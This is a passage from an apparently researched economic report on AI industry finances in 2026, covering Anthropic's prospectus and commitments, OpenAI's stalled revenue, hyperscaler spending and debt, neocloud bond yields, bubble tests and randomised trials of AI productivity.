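Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of the year Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, two and a half times what it spent on serving paying customers. Anthropic runs all of this work on one shared pool of machines, so its reported gross margin of about 85% depends partly on how it chooses to divide the cost, which it does not disclose.

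Anthropic's net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year is a poor guide to whether it can pay its bills. About $94 billion of the loss came from notes it had issued to investors, which rose in value as the company's valuation rose. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September. Together, these holdings were slightly larger than three months earlier, although Anthropic had raised no new capital in between.

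Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and the effect may be larger in the fourth quarter because some of the cuts came only in September. The blogger thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how Fable retains data, and a strong competing model from OpenAI. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

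Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, annual revenue would be $68 billion. The payments due that year would use up all of it, and Anthropic would have to pay its staff out of savings, which it could afford to do for some time.

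AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that roughly $213.8 billion of the commitments, about 24% of the total at the start of November, either carries termination rights or depends on conditions that must be met first. For example, Anthropic or the chip-rental company Lambda can cancel $34.9 billion of their contract if Lambda does not secure a lease on the data centre in time.

### What Anthropic warns investors about

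Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of warnings in a prospectus of roughly 300. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the number of pages on a risk is poor evidence of how likely it is.

On regulation, Anthropic told investors that the US government could again take action like the June order against its newest models, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. It also described its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company is less worried about losing their contracts than about commercial customers delaying or cancelling purchases because of the dispute. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political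 risks.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) explains that future rules on dealings with China could limit where Anthropic deploys its models and whom it serves. Anthropic also warned that stricter rules in Western countries could help competitors elsewhere. Such rules might therefore reduce Anthropic's sales more than they reduce worldwide AI use.

The June order had no obvious effect on the accounts. In the second quarter, Anthropic grew 144% and made its first operating profit, but the order came into force only near the end of that quarter. The two models were probably too new to have earned much. Revenue might have grown faster without the order, but quarterly figures can't show whether it would have.

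Anthropic warns that it could have too little computing capacity or too much. With too little, it could not train competitive models or serve its customers properly. If it has too much, slow growth could leave it short of cash for its fixed costs and even lead to default, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* also quotes a warning that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed".

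Fixed contracts also make regulation more expensive. Anthropic's payments of $70.7 billion a year come to about $1.4 billion a week, and it would owe most of that even if a government stopped it from selling its best model. With $132 billion in savings, the company could afford a three-week hold, but a year-long hold could constrain it financially as well.

### Developers with other sources of money

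Google and Meta can bear losses on their models for longer because their large advertising businesses can cover those losses. They do not report a separate profit or loss for their frontier models, so their margins on those models cannot be compared with Anthropic's. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that many of its competitors have far greater financial resources.

Google also earns money when Anthropic does well. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud service, Rijo reports. This gives Google some protection if customers prefer Claude to its own Gemini models, but Google also bears the risk that Anthropic cannot pay.

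SpaceX's AI unit, which develops the Grok models, is in a similar position. It rents chips to a single competitor, Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the contract should reach full delivery in December 2026. At full delivery, it is worth about $37 billion a year, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's annualised revenue. This income is much less secure than Google's because either side can soon end the contract.

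### Products closed, rationed or repriced

When OpenAI closed Sora, total deployment probably fell by much less than Sora's usage, because the closure freed chips for other work. OpenAI presumably chose to close Sora because video earned less per chip than its other products. If so, the closure was partly a commercial decision, but it does not show that OpenAI lacked the money to keep Sora running.

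Anthropic has rationed use instead. It slowed access at busy times and added usage limits that frustrated many customers, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. The shortage of chips was part of the reason, but Anthropic also preferred to keep chips for research. Judging by its costs in the first half of the year, it could have raised its capacity to serve paying customers by about a quarter if it had moved a tenth of its research computing to them.

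The correction to GPT-6.2's usage limits had the most measurable effect, a cut of up to 29% for the heaviest users of the largest version. Subscribers who never reached their limits were unaffected, so the overall reduction was smaller, perhaps much smaller.

Other changes made frontier AI cheaper. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical work by about 25%. In October OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. OpenAI also opened its Dots agents, previously a $100 feature, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to an NDTV Profit headline. So OpenAI responded to flat revenue at least partly by giving more people access.

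Free access is the part of OpenAI's deployment most at risk if money runs short. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, and more than a billion others use it free. If OpenAI had to save money quickly, tightening free access could affect far more people than closing another product like Sora. But OpenAI has a reason to avoid this, because free users also see its adverts.

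### Weak demand or customers moving to rivals?

OpenAI's revenue could have stalled because customers wanted less AI or because they bought it elsewhere. The evidence on business customers favours the second explanation. Freedom Bunker, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes OpenRouter data on how businesses split their spending between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out, then fell to around 35%.

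Customers on OpenRouter can easily change models, so these swings are probably larger than those among businesses with long contracts. Market shares also don't show whether total spending rose or fell. But Anthropic could plausibly have taken all the revenue that OpenAI was missing. OpenAI's gap was about $12 billion annualised over two months, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, or nearly $22 billion annualised.

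Demand was strong through September. The two companies' combined revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter, from about $18 billion to $27 billion. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as they had a year before.

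The case for weak demand is stronger among consumers. OpenAI's number of paying subscribers rose only slightly in the third quarter, even as its total revenue grew by half. Consumers spent less than the company expected in October and November. OpenRouter's data cannot show whether consumers went to a competitor or were content with the free version. Many people may not have enough use for a better model to pay for one.

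Falling prices are a third possible explanation. Lianhe Zaobao's *OpenAI第四季营收增长放缓 比内部目标低20%* notes that both companies have cut the prices of some models. OpenAI's customers could therefore be using more and paying the same, in which case deployment would be growing without more revenue to support it.

Anthropic's fourth-quarter results should help to settle the question. If its revenue grows strongly, OpenAI probably lost customers to it. If both companies stall, weak demand or lower prices would be the likelier cause. The Journal reported in April that OpenAI had missed its targets for users and revenue, yet its sales were growing rapidly by the third quarter, so two months of figures may not show a lasting trend.

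Customers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic would not reduce deployment, but it would not help the industry pay its bills either. The two companies have together committed about $1.2 trillion through 2030. That is roughly $300 billion a year, or 2.8 times their combined annualized third-quarter revenue. They can meet those commitments in full only if customers spend far more on AI overall or investors make up the difference.

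## What investors and lenders are doing

By early December 2026, investors and lenders were still funding the data centres behind frontier AI, but more selectively. The largest cloud companies were spending more than ever, while the bonds of one heavily indebted neocloud (a smaller company that rents out AI computing capacity) had fallen until they yielded 16%. OpenAI was in between. In its reduced funding round, it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. The lower valuation was still 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue.

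### Record spending and shrinking cash

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They had spent about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025, and about $250 billion in the whole of 2024. Their plans for 2026 grew during the year and then held steady:

| Planned capex for 2026 | As of January | As of July | As of October |
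|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft cut its plan because suppliers were late delivering capacity, so the cut doesn't indicate lost confidence. The companies have given no figures for 2027, but they have told investors to expect more spending, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

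The cash from their existing businesses is not growing fast enough to pay for this spending. In July, Daily Sabah published a Reuters analysis of forecasts for the four companies and Oracle. It showed their combined annual operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in) rising by $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their annual capex rises by $534 billion. If the five spend about $1 trillion on capex in 2027, the forecast increase implies they spent roughly $470 billion in 2025.

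The four largest companies' free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Of the four, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the latest quarter.

Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in its latest quarter, when analysts had expected it to be close to zero. Cai and Sriram (2026), in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, report that the previous quarter was the company's first with negative free cash flow in 22 years on the stock market. Data centres explain only part of the latest figure, because a European fine and a growing stock of chips for sale made it worse. Alphabet has also committed to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy in future years, more than four times its capex for 2026, so it could not cut back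 quickly.

Cloud computing sales are the best argument that the spending will pay off. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter, up from 82% in the second, and growth at Microsoft's Azure rose from 43% to 48%. Google Cloud also has $561 billion of signed orders and expects to turn more than 55% into revenue within two years. That would average at least $154 billion a year, a quarter more than its current annualized revenue.

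Some of these orders depend on the AI developers whose finances are in doubt. Anthropic's commitment of about $121 billion to Google could account for more than a fifth of Google Cloud's orders. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, warns in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that circular financing between suppliers and AI developers is widespread and that companies disclose little about the terms. Cloud growth is therefore weaker evidence of demand from final users than it looks.

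### Borrowing, share issues and credit ratings

The largest cloud companies used to pay for investment out of their own cash. In 2025 they sold more than $100 billion of bonds (BIS, *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, 2026), and by June 2026 they had passed their 2025 total (Kitco, *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars*, 2026). Morgan Stanley forecasts nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt sales worldwide in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure (Zawya, 2026).

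Strong companies have had little trouble selling bonds. IESE Insight (2026) reports that Meta received $125 billion of orders for a $30 billion bond sale in October 2025, and that Alphabet later sold a 100-year bond. Alphabet also plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion the same way, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The two share sales would together pay for about a quarter of the four companies' capex in 2026. New shares dilute existing owners, but the company never has to repay the money.

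Hyperscalers' published debt leaves out some of their obligations. A hyperscaler can take a minority stake in a separate company, which borrows to build a data centre and leases it to the hyperscaler. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". Meta, for example, has a 20% stake in projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and its lease payments start in 2028 and 2029.

The rating agency Moody's warned in July that capital spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave. It saw little immediate danger to the ratings of the first four, but Oracle's credit is much weaker. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that Moody's rated Oracle two notches above junk with a negative outlook, and that S&P had cut it to one notch above junk in June.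 Many funds cannot hold junk bonds, so a cut to junk could leave Oracle with fewer lenders. Oracle's capital spending in the year to May was $55.7 billion, well above its operating cash flow of $32 billion.

### Falling shares and a record flotation

On 29 October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion of market value. Alphabet fell 13% and accounted for about $500 billion of the loss. Investors were worried about both AI spending and Google's search business. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Google earns less from searches in its chatbot-style AI Mode, and that search advertising was growing more slowly. Part of the fall therefore came from people using more AI, and that part does not suggest that deployment is slowing.

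Technology shares kept falling in November. The Nasdaq index had its worst November since 2008, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*, and Nvidia lost 25.5%. Nvidia's chief executive also resigned and returned that month, so doubts about AI can't explain all of the stock's fall.

Anthropic went public in the middle of this, on 19 November, and still had the largest IPO on record. The Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts the base offering at about $81 billion, while CzechCrunch gives a total of more than $100 billion. Even the smaller sum exceeds the $70.7 billion Anthropic has committed to pay in the year to September 2027. The shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors were evidently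 still willing to fund a frontier developer on this scale if they believed in its growth.

None of the four hyperscalers cut its 2026 plans in response to the October falls. But they had published those plans with the results that caused the falls, so the first real test of whether the falls affect their spending will be the 2027 budgets they announce early next year.

### The sell-off in neocloud debt

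CoreWeave, which rents much of its computing capacity to AI developers, owes at least $35 billion. In June it sold bonds at a yield of 9.675%. Their price then fell, which raised the yield for new buyers. CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* reports that the yield had reached 15% by mid-October, and by 6 November it was above 16%. At that yield, a buyer pays roughly 77 cents for each dollar that CoreWeave must repay in 2032.

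The fall in price makes new borrowing more expensive for CoreWeave, which needs a lot of it, but does not change the interest on bonds it has already sold. An analyst quoted in Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates* expects the company to use up about $80 billion of cash over three and a half years. If it borrowed all of that at 16% instead of 9.675%, its interest bill would eventually be about $5 billion a year higher. It can probably get a lower rate by offering its chips or customer contracts as security.

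Weak demand for AI is only one possible cause of these market moves. Unexpectedly high inflation pushed up government bond yields on 14 October, the day CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%, and *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that the trigger for the selling was hard to identify. One investment manager told Mint that the danger was how much CoreWeave had to borrow, not necessarily demand for computing. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that linked the November rise to new political obstacles to data centres. If CNBC is right, politics caused part of what looks like a purely financial constraint.

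Less than a year earlier, lenders had seemed to treat AI as an ordinary risk. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) compared loans from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies without going through a bank or the bond market. AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, and other borrowers paid 6.1. Shareholders, meanwhile, were paying for extraordinary growth, so at least one of the two groups was probably wrong. CoreWeave's bonds suggest that lenders have since begun to distinguish weak AI borrowers from strong ones.

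### How a loss of confidence would reach users

If lenders stop trusting neoclouds, they usually cannot demand early repayment of existing loans just because bond prices have fallen, so data centres already running stay open. The neocloud first loses funding for its next data centre. A developer that had counted on the new capacity then has to find it elsewhere, pay more or do without. Users feel the effects last, through tighter limits, higher prices or a longer wait for better models.

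| Link | Length of commitment | What changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lender to neocloud | 4.7 years for an average private credit loan to an AI company; about six years for CoreWeave's June bond | New loans become expensive or unavailable |
| Neocloud or cloud company to developer | From 90 days' notice (Anthropic's SpaceXAI contract, from early 2027) to 2033 or later (its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft) | The supplier delays or cancels new capacity |
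| Developer to user | Often a month for subscribers; many business customers can leave at any time | The developer tightens limits or raises prices |

Long supply contracts protect users from a sudden loss of service, and if lenders stopped funding new capacity, users might not notice for a year or more. Developers have much less protection, because users can leave within weeks while supply contracts run for years. A crisis could therefore start with users leaving and spread to lenders, who would then refuse to fund new capacity.

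If a neocloud went bankrupt, its chips would probably stay in use, as would a bankrupt developer's models. A buyer who got the chips cheaply could charge less, so lenders might lose heavily while users paid lower prices. But a legal dispute could interrupt service for a while.

Neoclouds also account for only about 8% of AI capital spending, compared with 80% for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, according to estimates from the Swiss bank UBS (Asianet Newsable, 2026). UBS expects total spending of $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027. If neoclouds spent nothing in 2027 and everyone else kept to the forecast, spending would still rise 29%, to about $1.29 trillion. UBS therefore thinks delayed projects, higher borrowing costs and mergers are more likely than a general collapse.

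The 8% figure understates the danger to particular developers. OpenAI rents from CoreWeave and has large contracts with Oracle, which is outside both groups UBS describes. Hyperscalers also rent capacity from other companies when they cannot build fast enough. If neoclouds stopped expanding, OpenAI could run short of computing power while Google, which builds most of its own, was largely unaffected. Some of OpenAI's customers would presumably move to Google or Anthropic, so total deployment would fall by less than OpenAI's own.

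A general slowdown would require the hyperscalers to cut back. UBS lists several developments that could cause one, including much slower revenue growth at AI developers, lower use of cloud capacity, and cheaper AI that doesn't attract enough extra use. OpenAI's stalled revenue fits the first, but cloud growth was still accelerating in the third quarter.

### What tests for a bubble can show

A share price contains a bubble if it is higher than the company's future profits can justify, because buyers expect to sell to someone else for even more. Nobody can observe those future profits, so the usual statistical tests look at how the price moves. In simplified form, they estimate:

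price this period = constant + δ × price last period + random change

If δ equals 1, the price wanders with no tendency to accelerate, but if δ is above 1, each increase tends to make the next one larger. Ignoring the other two terms, a price with a weekly δ of 1.02 doubles in 35 weeks. The tests estimate δ over many periods, and a period counts as a bubble if δ is clearly above 1.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, show that a useful new technology can produce the same pattern. They simulated share prices without a bubble, in which a technology raised dividend growth for some years before the effect faded. A standard test that should have falsely detected a bubble in 5% of cases did so in 93% or 100%, depending on whether it used prices or the price-dividend ratio.

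Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the rise in real share prices could be explained by productivity, investment in information technology and patents, and tested the remainder for explosive growth. They found it from December 1999 to March 2000, during the dotcom boom. For the AI rally of 2020–2025, they found none in the overall index, but some signs of it for Tesla and Apple. However, a bubble can itself encourage companies to invest and file patents, so the method may remove part of the bubble too. The researchers therefore do not treat their result as proof that there was no speculation. Their data also end before the falls of late 2026.

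*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) reaches a different result with a test that allows for calm and turbulent periods in the market. It finds widespread bubble-like behaviour in the daily share prices of 12 large technology and chip companies, most strongly at Alphabet and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC in the current cycle. The test flags fewer companies than a standard one, but it does not remove the effect of technology on profits, so the criticism by Chen and colleagues still applies. Both papers could be right about the price movements they measure.

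Neither test helps much in predicting when deployment might slow. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble to April 1995 and its collapse to September 2000, so anyone who expected a collapse soon after the first signal would have been five years early. They also find that a bubble in Nvidia's shares ended in August 2024, but annual capex at the four largest cloud companies has almost tripled since then.

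A bubble can increase deployment while it lasts, because investors pay for capacity that customers alone would not fund. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies competing for a few dominant positions. Each invests more than it would if it took account of the harm to the others. Using data from company accounts and published deals, the paper estimates that total investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and about three times that level where demand responds less to price.

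Returning to the efficient level would mean cutting investment by a third in the first case and by two-thirds in the second. Deployment would fall by much less at first, since existing chips would keep running. In the model, larger booms also end in deeper busts, and one company's failure can spread through the investments and contracts that connect it to others.

Wang and Chen argue that asking whether all of AI is a bubble makes little sense. They see the greatest danger in private AI developers, unprofitable applications and speculative data-centre projects, and much less in established suppliers with large profits. The neocloud sell-off fits that view better than October's record fall at Alphabet does.

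### Reactions to revenue news and to regulation

Investors reacted sharply on 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. The table measures this reaction by subtracting the Nasdaq 100's 2.6% fall from each company's share price change, as given in *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026). This method is cruder than an event study, which would compare each share's return with the return predicted by its usual relationship to the market.

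| Company | Change on 4 December | Change relative to the Nasdaq 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12.2% | −9.6 points |
| Oracle | −9.4% | −6.8 points |
| Nvidia | −7.8% | −5.2 points |
| Microsoft | −3.7% | −1.1 points |
| Alphabet | −2.2% | +0.4 points |
| Meta | −0.3% | +2.3 points |
| Anthropic | +4.1% | +6.7 points |

CoreWeave and Oracle, which depend heavily on OpenAI, lost the most, while OpenAI's main competitor gained. Investors seem to have expected at least some of OpenAI's customers to move to Anthropic. But Broadcom and AMD, which sell chips to a wide range of customers, also fell about 8%, so investors were probably worried about total spending as well. A report that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late may also have contributed to its fall, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). CoreWeave's shares usually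 swing more than the market, so its fall was less unusual than it looks in the table.

The government's June order to Anthropic is much harder to assess. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded at the time, so no event study can directly measure how the order changed either company's market value. Amazon and Alphabet, which sell computing capacity to Anthropic, are poor substitutes because too many other things affect their share prices. The large falls in October and December therefore do not show that investors fear weak revenue more than regulation.

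Five months after the order, investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares in its flotation, even though the prospectus warned that the government could issue a similar order again. This suggests they did not expect regulation to ruin the company, though they might have paid more without that risk. Now that Anthropic is listed, its share price would directly reflect investors' reaction to another order, but a small fall could mean that they had already allowed for occasional government holds when they bought the shares.

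## Experiments and surveys on whether customers gain

Investors will keep funding developers only if they expect customers to pay enough eventually, and customers will pay only if AI is worth more than it costs. Randomised trials give the clearest evidence on whether it is. Researchers give an AI tool to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from the others and compare the results. Workers' estimates of the time they save can be badly wrong.

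### Trials of recent tools

The best-known trials tested tools that are now out of date. Those tools suggested code or answered questions, whereas newer agents can carry out a whole task. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites trials in which customer-support staff became 14–15% more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished a set task 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. Three company trials with 4,867 programmers found a combined increase of 26% in completed tasks, according to Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026).

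METR, a research group that tests AI models, found the opposite in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. METR (2026) then ran a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The table compares both trials with a more recent one on design work.

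| Participants | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 newly recruited programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |
| 50 product designers (published 2026) | −17% | −34% to 0% |
| 50 product managers (published 2026) | −35% | −51% to −19% |

METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR collected the trial data before GPT-6 or Fable 5 came out.

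METR's trouble finding participants is evidence of demand. Some programmers turned down $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose themselves because they would have had to do half of the work without AI. METR had paid $150 an hour in its first trial, so the lower rate probably contributed to the refusals. Still, people who refuse to work without a product are likely to keep paying for it, even if timed trials don't show that it saves them time.

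Four employees of the software company Figma ran the design trial, which tested Figma's tool for turning written instructions into designs (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*). An outside firm recruited the participants and timed them on three edits to a mock social media app. Half of each profession got the tool. Across both professions, those who finished were about 20% faster with it, but a second method of analysis found no clear time saving for designers. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

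Product managers, who design less often, gained more. On the hardest edit, the tool raised their completion rate by 38 percentage points. This makes the time comparison less reliable, because some managers who finished with AI would not have finished without it. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit among 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 German vocational schools. Randomly assigned access to AI raised their productivity by 26–31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. A tool that lets more people do a job may be easier to sell than one that makes experts slightly faster.

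In skilled professional work, quality has sometimes improved more than speed. For *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) gave a Google drafting assistant to two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Independent attorneys graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Lawyers with the assistant scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without it after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. If scores are normally distributed, the 90-day gain would lift an average lawyer to about the 65th percentile.

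La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* reports that the same lawyers saved only about 10 minutes on a 112-minute task in the first test, and that the saving after 90 days was not statistically conclusive. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. Google funded the trial and employs six of the study's seven authors, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

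Better models seem to produce larger gains. In a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota, AI improved their summaries of legal sources by 50–70%. The researchers note in *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* (National Law Review) that earlier studies with older models had found smaller improvements. But students who had already written strong memos often made them worse when they revised them with AI.

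Other trials also found that the benefit depends on the task. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) tested 128 office workers at a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at all three tasks but lowered the quality of their work when they had to gather information. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared a coding agent with a chatbot that made 54 computer science students write the code themselves. The agent's users produced more accurate code at first but understood it less well, and they did no better when they had to extend it without help. They still preferred the agent, so weaker understanding may harm an employer more than the company selling the tool.

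### From a faster task to a more profitable firm

A firm gains less than its workers do if AI speeds up only part of the work. Code-related tasks take up 30–40% of the time in a software project, according to *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026). The saving on a whole project is then roughly:

project time saved = share of time spent on code × saving on code

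If coding makes up 35% of a project's time and that time falls by 20%, the project takes 7% less time. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only 35% shorter.

Other stages can also slow down when programmers produce more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' productivity within a year. It placed no limit on their AI use, so the price of AI did not hold them back. The company measured success by the number of approved code changes per engineer, which may not match the value of the software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, makes the same objection to similar figures from Anthropic. Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code likewise gives little indication of how much more Google earns.

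Time saved on tasks does not necessarily reduce the wage bill. *AI and the Productivity Trap* describes a survey of 3,000 Japanese employees, who reported that tasks took 16.7% less time with AI. Only about a quarter of the AI users worked fewer hours, and those who did put 61% of the time they had freed back into work. InfoCom's *ActivTrak* (2026) reports activity records from 9,140 office workers, in which working days averaged 8.4–9.1 hours for AI users and 7.6 for non-users. AI may not be the cause, since busy people have more reason to use it. An employer can still benefit from the extra work, but only if there is demand for it.

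The strongest evidence that AI can raise a firm's revenue comes from an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) showed a randomly chosen group how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The largest revenue gains were in the top tenth, so a typical startup probably gained much less than the average suggests.

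The researchers gave the startups information, not access to AI, so the result suggests the startups lacked knowledge of where to use it. Large companies probably find it harder than startups to rearrange their work. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that most businesses using AI in the state had made no operational changes to support it. Much of the benefit may therefore come later, which is encouraging for developers' revenue in 2030 but does little for their revenue in 2027.

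### How much of the gain a developer can keep

If an employee costs $100,000 a year and AI saves 10% of their time, the saving is worth up to $10,000 a year to the employer. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, so it pays for itself if it saves the employee about six minutes a week. If the gains measured in the trials are real, even the smallest would justify a cheap subscription.

These savings may not justify the roughly $300 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to spend through 2030. If the two companies could charge a tenth of the saving in this example, or $1,000 per employee, they would need customers with 300 million such employees to cover that spending. If they could charge half, they would need 60 million. Agents that do much more of a job could increase the saving per employee, and the companies also earn money from consumers and adverts.

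Competition between developers lets businesses that buy AI keep more of the gain, but they may then lose it to their own customers. If every law firm can draft patents more cheaply, clients will expect lower fees. A firm may still have to pay for AI to keep up with its rivals, even though its profits have not risen. Surveys that find little effect on profit can therefore understate how much firms are willing to pay.

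In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) doubt that workplace tools will earn enough and expect entertainment to become a main source of income. They cite a five-week study in which people's motivation to use AI for entertainment rose more than their motivation to use it for practical purposes. OpenAI's decision to close its video generator, Sora, counts against this prediction, at least while chips are scarce.

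### Adoption, spending and failed pilots

Business use of AI is still growing, although most firms do not use it. Between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share was about 37% (Digital Watch, *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter accounted for 32% of employment.

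Firms do not seem to be losing interest in AI. According to TechInformed, just over 20% expected in late 2025 to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, by contrast, adoption grew more slowly than firms had expected. Comparisons with older US figures can mislead because the Census Bureau changed its question. It used to ask about AI in producing goods and services, and the measured share nearly doubled when it began asking about "any business function" (Ramp, *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*). In the EU, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025, according to official figures reported in The Brussels Times (*One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*).

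The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* reports that in a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 6% attributed 5% or more of their operating profit to it. A company that owed 3% of its profit to AI would fall below the 5% threshold but still have good reason to renew its subscription.

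The widely quoted claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by an MIT project called NANDA. The report drew on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 managers and a review of about 300 public projects. About 20% of organisations had piloted a custom AI tool, and 5% had put one into successful use. Roughly a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, and most of the 95% counted as failures had never run one. About 40% of organisations were using general-purpose chatbots successfully. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the tools predate the 2026 models.

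Adoption surveys are also a poor measure of revenue, because they count a firm with one $20 subscription the same as a firm that spends millions. The steep rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers is more informative, but large increases by a few big customers could hide many cancellations by small ones.

### Why firms do not use AI

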